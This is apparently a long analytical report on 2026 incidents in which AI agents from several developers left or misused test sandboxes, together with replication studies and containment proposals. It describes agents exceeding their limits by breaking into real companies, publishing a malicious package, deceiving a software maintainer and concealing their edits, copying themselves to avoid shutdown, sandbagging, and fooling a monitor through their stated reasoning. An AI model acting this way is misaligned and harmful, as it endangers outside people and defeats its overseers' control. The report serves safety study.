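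On 1 July, six days before OpenAI resumed the evaluations, the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel warned more generally that current safeguards could not keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. By then, OpenAI had much more specific evidence from its own network. The panel followed its report with a brief on the incident on 21 September.

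### How independent the investigation was

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, along with details of the attack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published theirs.

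The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30 per cent of the messages related to the attack. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back to study a fuller set. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board, so the account of what the agents did there is fairly complete.

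The investigators could not read all of the transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to search and summarise them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the research prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down.

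Several important subjects were outside the agreed scope:

- the earlier incidents in training, and how the behaviour arose there;
- the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation and of the remedies it planned;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The terms of access can be criticized for giving OpenAI, the company under investigation, too much control. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine. It could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

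Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

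That assurance and OpenAI's continued sharing of data are good reasons to trust the investigators' account of how the agents behaved, but they don't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. Almost everything the public knows about who noticed what in May and June, and why the tests resumed in July, comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators had no chance to check OpenAI's report before it came out. Anyone deciding whether to let a company supervise its own dangerous tests most needs an outside check on those facts, and California's lawsuit may bring out more of them.

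### What a restriction would have changed

A ban on replication and escape tests would not have covered ExploitGym, which is a cyber evaluation. The agents left their sandboxes because doing so looked like a way to score better. A rule that restricts tests based on what they are meant to measure will therefore miss some dangerous ones.

Limits on testing also would not have stopped the behaviour from starting, because agents first communicated without permission during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed and tried to break through the package server to reach them. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file about proteins and left a note for any agent that might have it. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, agents in an unrelated research task were using exposed credentials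 to write to Hugging Face's site.

Training may then have made this more likely. OpenAI found cases in which an agent got around the limits of its environment, completed the task and received a reward, which taught the model to do the same again. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over the course of one of the training runs behind the research prototype.

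Even so, the test itself contributed a good deal to the break-in. It gave persistent agents a lot of time, very little supervision, and hacking problems that many of them could not solve. In late July, OpenAI reported that it had found no other activity by its models as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Cancelling the test or, as Olson argued, air-gapping it would probably have prevented this break-in. But the model would still have had the same tendencies, and OpenAI's staff would still have been using it for research.

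Defenders of such tests can point out that OpenAI set out to measure agents working separately and learned by accident that a large group of them could do much more. A test that keeps every agent isolated would underestimate what they could do together. But OpenAI could have studied this deliberately by letting agents cooperate on a closed network.

The case more strongly supports rules about what an agent can reach and when staff must stop it, provided those rules apply to training as well as testing. On 27 June, the staff on call had a report of port scanning and knew which evaluation had caused it, but nothing required them to end the run. A rule that stopped any run at the first unauthorised internet connection would have applied a month earlier.

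## Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach Hugging Face. In most of the other 2026 tests that touched real systems, the agents had no barrier to break because somebody had left the internet connected, by mistake or on purpose. News reports often obscured this difference. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* described Claude as having escaped its test environment. Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, explaining that, according to Anthropic, the models did not escape.

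When an agent breaks out of its sandbox, testers learn that it can defeat that sandbox and that they need a better one. An agent that uses a connection left open by accident shows how it behaves without containment, but not whether it could escape. A better sandbox would not prevent that kind of accident if nobody checked whether the sandbox was online.

Open connections may also be the more common problem. In August, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found that models had taken advantage of various configuration mistakes, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi model was also able to exceed its test limits because the list of places it could contact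 was too permissive.

### Internet access by mistake

The break-ins during Irregular's misconfigured tests involved Google's Gemini as well as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular traces the publicly reported problem to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of three incidents involved a different scenario.

Anthropic's incidents are the best documented. All occurred during capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts incorrectly described the models as offline and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

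Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and attacked it anyway. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four separate runs, after failing for most of the run, the model discovered a real company with almost the same name. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The company being real did not make the model stop in any of the four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data, retrieved their chat histories and deleted an account.

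Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It considered that it might be on the real internet and wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay", but it concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. It also tried to get money for a phone number to register an account.

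The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic (2026) believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. When these systems began installing its package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. One system leaked login credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into a company's systems, believing they were part of the exercise. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reported that one of Anthropic's models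 chose not to pursue an attack. If this refers to the research model, it is too generous, because the model stopped only after it had broken in.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It guessed a password in one case and used login details exposed online in the other two, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google says Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped each time it identified a real company. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google saw no harm and no misalignment.

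Google learned of the break-ins from Irregular in late July, but confirmed them publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies invite researchers to find and report security flaws in their systems. The comparison is weak because these three companies had not invited Gemini to do so. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, treats the details as provisional because Google has published no technical report.

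Even less is known about Meta's case, in which a model exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. OpenAI gave a little more detail about its own case. Like Opus 4.7, its model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and it also found and used credentials for operating the site.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in the test that went wrong in July 2026. Seven models made 122 attempts at two simulated networks, and in 10 of those attempts an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

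In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

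The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. A run that began after another had misbehaved was therefore not an independent test of a model's behavior.

AISI found no resulting harm, in large part because people outside the test were careful. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on any technical barrier.

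The agents' instructions were clearer than those in Anthropic's incidents, but still incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it did not cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake cannot explain all of the misbehavior.

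### An escape that the testers asked for

The Claude Mythos Preview test is the only one of these cases in which the testers wanted the model to get out. Anthropic described it in April 2026 in the model's system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests and behaviour. Testers told an earlier version of the model to get past the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher, and it did both, according to AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity*. The researcher learned of the model's success from an unexpected email while in a park, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

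The model sent the email, the best-known part of the story, because it had been instructed to. It then went beyond its instructions by posting about its exploits on several obscure but public websites, Futurism reported. The escape would not count as a control incident under the US definition, because the testers had asked for it, but the posts might. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* blurs this distinction by citing both the escape and the posts as examples of reckless, deceptive and unauthorised behaviour.

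The model passed an escape test, but it did not show that it could replicate. Its weights were on a different computer from the sandbox, and it did not show that it could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

Even so, the test was riskier than it needed to be. It lacked the second barrier that AISI's escape benchmark has, so the agent reached the real internet. The researcher who received the email was evidently not watching the run. The offline, supervised checks that Anthropic now asks of its partners would have prevented the posts.

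### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. Four of the six attacked the same company in the same exercise, so there were three separate incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs.

Neither figure is a general accident rate, partly because the review missed an incident. An AI agent searching for the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January.

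The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. The seven known runs amount to about one in every 69 million transcripts. The apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold, even though the number of known accidents had risen, because the wider search included training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents.

The danger of a run depends heavily on the task, the model and the network. AISI's figures show that the rate can be much higher when agents have open internet access and a hard cyber task.

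| Set of runs | Runs | Runs with unauthorised activity | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's test, all models | 122 | 10 | About 1 in 12 |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | About 1 in 5 |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 |
| AISI's test, five other models | 44 | 0 | None seen |

The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins while AISI also counted failed attempts and lesser breaches. But Anthropic's average would badly mislead a tester planning a run like AISI's. The length of a run matters too. Anthropic's seven break-ins happened in runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular found that its incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a simulation.

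Outsiders also have little chance of correcting the count. When Anthropic published its July report, two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. It has since notified everyone affected, but it could do so only because it had found the incidents itself. Irregular would not tell The Record whether any companies beyond those already known had experienced the problem. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but that result depends partly on how good the scan was.

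Anthropic's wider search may have missed incidents because it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler filter had flagged. When the company tried one of its Claude-based monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The wider search did find all four known incidents again, but similar reasoning in other transcripts could have hidden more.

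### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had been given false information about the network and were carrying out the requested attacks. The most recent of the three had stopped on its own, which the company took as a reason for cautious optimism.

By 31 August, Anthropic was also citing two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. By then, its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents many times, changing the evidence the model saw to test whether its actions changed.

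The Mythos 5 findings are the strongest evidence against the July judgement. The researchers showed the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1 per cent, so it seems that it could read the evidence but did not read it fairly.

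In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, stronger evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped the original plan every time only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

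The research model's decision to stop, which had given Anthropic some optimism in July, may have been largely luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The real company's name did make a difference, since the model never stopped when the researchers replaced it with a fictional one.

Other results support the operational explanation. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence had no effect. A notice that access was forbidden, however, cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the site from 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction from the user cut it to zero. A clear statement of scope might have prevented that incident, but it would probably have needed repeating. A similar reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing in the model's context,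 but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier.

Some of the models also had no way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept it from quitting. It tried seven more times. When Anthropic gave the research model permission to quit and a working command to do so, it always abandoned the task within four steps of finding that its target was gone. A reliable way to quit might have prevented two of the four incidents.

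Anthropic's July explanation therefore accounts well for how the models reached real systems, but poorly for what Mythos 5 did once it was there. The AISI test gives further reason to doubt that this operational explanation is complete. Mythos 5 had internet access by design and a list of permitted targets, yet it still tried to deceive real people. It also misbehaved in a much larger share of runs than the other models tested, although the exact difference is unreliable because the runs were linked. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents, but in the AISI test the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

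Training may be part of the reason. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not continue. The company released the other version, partly because its staff found that version much more usable, and now considers it a mistake to have left out that training. It has not identified a single root cause.

Newer models behave better in simulations, but not well enough to make containment unnecessary. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had said, correctly, that the environment was fake, so it is unclear how often they would do the same on the real internet.

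Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, and other AI models graded many of the results. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. Google has published no comparable experiments on Gemini, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini would reliably stop or usually carry on, as Anthropic's research model did.

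## What the tests have found, and what was done with the results

Testing can cause accidents like these, so defenders of risky tests have to show that developers learn something new from the results and act on it. Researchers have been publishing replication tests since 2023, and the early results seem to contradict each other.

### Replication tests from 2023 to 2025

In METR's 2023 study, Kinniment and colleagues ran four agents once on each of the twelve tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they often proposed sensible plans and carried out many of the steps.

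One attempt at the phishing task shows the kind of mistake that stopped the agents. In a run of more than a hundred actions, the agent delegated research on the student without mentioning that the student was at Harvard. The research turned up a different person with the same name, and the agent personalised the email for that person.

The researchers were less confident about the next generation of models. Their tests could not give good assurance about models trained with, for example, 100 times as much effective computing power, unless someone also tested those models partway through training.

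In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that models much smaller than the leading ones could already replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes their tests of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each model ran as an agent with a command line, starting in a folder that held its own program and weights. The researchers told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, then left it alone. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

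The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five. Neither ever refused. In three trials, the Llama agent failed to work out what a copy of itself would need, and in one of these it started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's model. Another attempt failed when an agent shut down the server running its own model.

The researchers also reported that an agent could avoid shutdown by replicating. However, they had added code that detected the shutdown signal and prompted the agent to replicate before it was killed. The experiment showed that somebody could build such a system, but the agent did not come up with the idea.

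The follow-up study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), covered 32 systems, 11 of which replicated themselves. To succeed, an agent had to log in to a target device that had only basic software, transfer its files there, install whatever was missing and start the copy. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

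This time, the researchers also described cases in which an agent working on something else noticed that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. That is more troubling than replicating on instruction, although the researchers had designed the scenario to test for this behavior.

### Copying files and surviving in the open

The Fudan results do not show that these systems could survive outside a laboratory. Of the abilities in METR's definition, the agents showed only that they could install themselves and adapt to some technical problems while doing so. The researchers supplied the computers, and the copies had no bills to pay and no hosting company trying to remove them.

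The choice of models also made the task easier. Pan and colleagues used open-weight models so that a copy would not depend on a developer's server, as a copy of the GPT-4 agent would have in 2023. But the agent therefore already had access to the weights. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of a guarded data centre, which may be the hardest step for the most capable systems. And since anyone can copy an open-weight model, an agent that can do so adds little danger until it can also find computers to run on.

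Pan and colleagues argued that their test was more demanding than the ones OpenAI and Google had used to report a low risk. Those companies tested separate steps, such as installing another model, whereas a copy in the Fudan test could then replicate itself. The criticism is fair, and the Fudan experiments also showed that researchers can run one version of a full replication test on an isolated machine. The study's warning that AI systems might "form an AI species" and collude against humans goes far beyond what the experiments measured.

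AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tested some of what the Fudan task left out. It covered four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's control, installing copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for a long time. AISI tried five leading models on 20 groups of tasks. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine.

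The models could rent computers from cloud companies and extract weights from systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would run reliably over time. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replication but were improving quickly.

The studies mostly agree once we separate the tasks. By 2024, some fairly small models could copy a model onto an available computer, but getting and keeping the computer was still hard in 2025.

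### Replication and autonomy in late 2026

Those remaining difficulties now look less reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of other people's computers, and one of the agents in AISI's test invented several identities to deceive a software maintainer. Earlier agents had struggled with similar tasks. But controlling a computer for a few days falls far short of installing a large model on it and keeping the model running while the owner tries to remove it. Hugging Face shut the agents out within three days.

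Recent evidence about autonomy comes mainly from models doing AI research rather than replicating themselves. The two are related because METR's definition of replication includes an agent's ability to improve itself. In August 2026, Anthropic's models carried out 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. That figure comes from a University of Cambridge paper summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

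METR examined this work in much more detail, using internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff. It estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

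METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Even a plausible crossing matters, because such a threshold is meant to give a developer time to prepare.

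### Decisions that changed after a test

The replication studies had little chance of stopping a release, because nearly all the models they tested were already public. Meta and Alibaba had published the weights of the first two models tested at Fudan months before the test. Nobody could recall those models, though Pan and colleagues could still call for international action.

Tests of other abilities have changed releases, most clearly that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in nearly all important software, including every major operating system and browser. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept entirely from public use. Anthropic gave it to cybersecurity firms through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar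 tool.

Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. Amodei had an obvious reason to stress the sacrifice, but a delay of about four months was a substantial change of plan for a company in a close race.

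The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is strong evidence that tests can influence a developer, but weaker evidence for the most hazardous tests. The escape test in which the model emailed a researcher attracted a lot of attention, but Mowshowitz attributed the decision to the model's ability to find software flaws. Testers can measure that ability by giving the model its own copy of a program, without giving it access to anyone else's computer.

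Amodei gave another example from biology. Anthropic put very strict safeguards on its models after worrying results in uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It had also blocked potential attempts to use the models for bioweapons. The safeguards stop many legitimate questions, and competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Here too, test results led to a precaution with substantial drawbacks, and the trials did not require an agent to break out of anything.

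In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results. The model had performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest with users about what it had done, PYMNTS reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Reports differ on whether this was a delay or a cancellation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, also noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over its agents' behaviour. OpenAI therefore had other reasons to appear careful. Even so, it held back a more capable model after its staff raised concerns, mainly about what the model tended to do, which dangerous-capability tests do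 not measure.

Escapes have also changed decisions, but the ones that did so in 2026 were accidents. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model got out of its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it announced another pause after an agent on a search task found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. Defenders of escape tests could reasonably say that a planned test with a second barrier in place might have found such problems earlier. That argument supports testing the sandbox offline, but it doesn't justify connecting the test to the internet.

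In response to its own accidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

### When a model nears a threshold and the release goes ahead

A worrying result does not always delay a release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model was approaching AI Safety Level 4, the level above the protections the company had applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published a report of more than 50 pages on the model's sabotage risk instead of arguing about whether Opus 4.6 had formally reached that level, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*.

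Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the automated tests of autonomy that they could no longer show whether it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. They knew the model well from daily use, but they were few and worked for the company that wanted to release it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The criticism was about the quality of the evidence, and the conclusion could still be correct. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and would not reliably reach the right decision about a stronger model.

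Something similar happened with the models that METR thinks may have crossed the early warning threshold by July. Anthropic made models of the Mythos class generally available in June. METR made its judgement in November, too late to affect the release.

A developer can also respond to rising scores by revising the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company had changed its thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Such changes can be reasonable, since a company may have written a threshold before anyone knew what a dangerous model looks like. But they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the threshold had changed.

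The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less certain. In the new version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but it weakens the argument for running a risky test, because that argument relies on the developer acting on a bad result.

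### Why a reassuring result may mislead

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and described its report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

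The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples the company left out of the public report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto publication, but did neither. The review is more credible because Anthropic let such criticism appear, though METR could not independently check most of the underlying evidence.

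A judgement that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for every stronger model, and it depends on tests accurately measuring what the model can do. Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Anthropic lists several ways this might be wrong. For example, the models might be better at hiding their actions than the company believes, or their abilities might change suddenly as they grow larger.

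A capability test can fail because the model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked for this in Opus 4.6 by having an AI model search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal. The tests included versions of Opus 4.6 that were still in training.

If such a check finds no sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, it gives about 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all the transcripts contain sandbagging that the grader can recognise. That is a useful limit on obvious cases, but it does not cover cases the grader cannot recognise. And a model close to a threshold could stay below it by failing only a few decisive tasks.

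Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubted that developers could count on this for much longer. His doubt gets some support from another Anthropic test, in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without being caught. Earlier Claude models often gave themselves away by mentioning the task in their reasoning, but Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this.

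Opus 4.6 scored worse than its predecessors when run without extended reasoning. Anthropic was confident that the lower scores were genuine, but Mowshowitz was suspicious, since a model could fail deliberately to appear harmless. It is hard to settle this with the same test, because the score would be low either way. Elicitation, such as extra training on the task, can provide better evidence.

The other common worry is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that this may happen more often than the company believes. Recognising a test does not change what a model can do, so it undermines a capability test only if the model then holds back. It affects alignment tests more directly, because they are meant to show how a model behaves when it thinks its actions matter. Alignment test results kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, and a model that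 was better at spotting tests might have passed.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated exercise only when they had recognised it as fake, so their scores may overstate how dangerous they would be on the real internet. But a model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is at stake can still do real damage if it mistakes the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

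## Whether a test can be contained and still measure what it should

Testers could avoid nearly all harm to outsiders by running every test on a sealed network, but they would then have to infer how a model behaves in the real world from how it behaves in an artificial one. Live internet access lets an agent look up techniques and fetch tools. Real services have identity checks, security staff and odd faults that nobody would think to imitate. Testing under these conditions gives more informative results, but it also brings the agent into contact with people who never agreed to take part.

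A sealed test can badly understate what a model can do. Siddik cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of serious, publicly known software flaws when given the published description of each, but only 7 per cent without the descriptions. An agent with internet access might have looked them up. Testers can correct for this without a live connection by putting the descriptions inside the sandbox.

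Some realistic features add risk but very little information. OpenAI's agents could install software in July 2026 because they shared a server with a live internet connection. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that this access was "entirely unnecessary". He said the agents should have requested software from human operators or other agents, who would put it in a place the requesting agents could read from but not write to. This would slow a test down but probably wouldn't make the result less accurate.

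Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule for interpreting contained experiments: a claim about how a system will behave in use is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If testers keep perfect records of an agent taking over a simulated bank, they have shown that it can take over the simulation, but they can't claim much about real banks until somebody has compared the simulation with one.

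### Safer designs and what they leave out

Testing each step separately keeps an agent from completing the whole dangerous act, but it can hide how the steps combine. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) reduce the July break-in to four kinds of misbehaviour and observe that some were not egregious on their own. Leaving a stray file on a shared server looks untidy rather than dangerous, but the harm came from a chain of such actions over many thousands of runs.

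Simulated services and role-played victims protect outsiders as long as the sandbox contains the AI. But a simulated service has only the features its builders thought to include. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used offline systems to rebuild 96 reported incidents involving AI agents. For incidents in which an agent deleted files, they used a real command line inside a sandbox, because a simulated one would have hidden how real commands behave. Role-players know about the test, so their reactions may not show whether a stranger would be fooled.

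A human who approves each action can prevent a great deal of harm. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this with a simulated user who approved only what the task had asked for. None of the 135 sessions, across five models, ended in harm. GPT-5.6-luna finished 26 per cent of its tasks with this check, compared with 40 per cent without any defence, while the other four models finished a larger share with the check. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of tasks differed.

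Unlike the simulated user, a real overseer would get tired and sometimes misjudge an action. In a dangerous-capability test, an overseer who refuses an action may also prevent the behaviour the testers want to measure, which is a problem an ordinary user does not have.

Testing weaker models first gives some warning of what a stronger model will be able to do, but it predicts the stronger model's behavior poorly. In the same study, older or weaker models repeated the reported mistake in 23 cases where none of the five main models had done so. A tester who saw only the weaker models would have wrongly expected the main models to make the mistake in those cases. Testers can also make the opposite error, since a stronger model may attempt things its predecessor never tried.

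### Relaxing safeguards inside a boundary that stays in force

Nested containment leaves an agent fairly free inside one boundary and relies on a second boundary to protect everyone else. Lu described a general design for this in November 2026. The agents under test and any agents that help run the evaluation work in an inner sandbox, and Lu treats both as untrusted. The controls, monitors and records sit outside that sandbox but within the outer boundary, where no agent should be able to alter them. Testers may switch off safeguards in the sandbox, but the outer boundary stays in force.

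This arrangement changes when staff should step in. In ordinary use, an operator wants to block unsafe behaviour as early as possible. In a test, an agent that has left the inner sandbox may still be worth watching, to see whether it looks for another way out or recruits another agent. Lu would stop the run if the agent could affect real people or systems, exceeded the test's agreed limits, or acted in ways staff could no longer monitor properly.

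The design has four patterns, which Lu calls diverse supervisors, an independent verifier, silent monitoring and coordinated shutdown.

Diverse supervisors are people or AI models that assess an action before it takes effect. One might check whether the agent has permission for the action, while another considers how it could affect other systems. OpenAI allowed its agents to use the shared package server, so a supervisor that checked only permissions might have let them leave messages there. Another might have noticed that the messages connected agents that were supposed to work alone. Extra supervisors take time and computing power. They may also all overlook the same thing, so their agreement does not prove that an action is safe.

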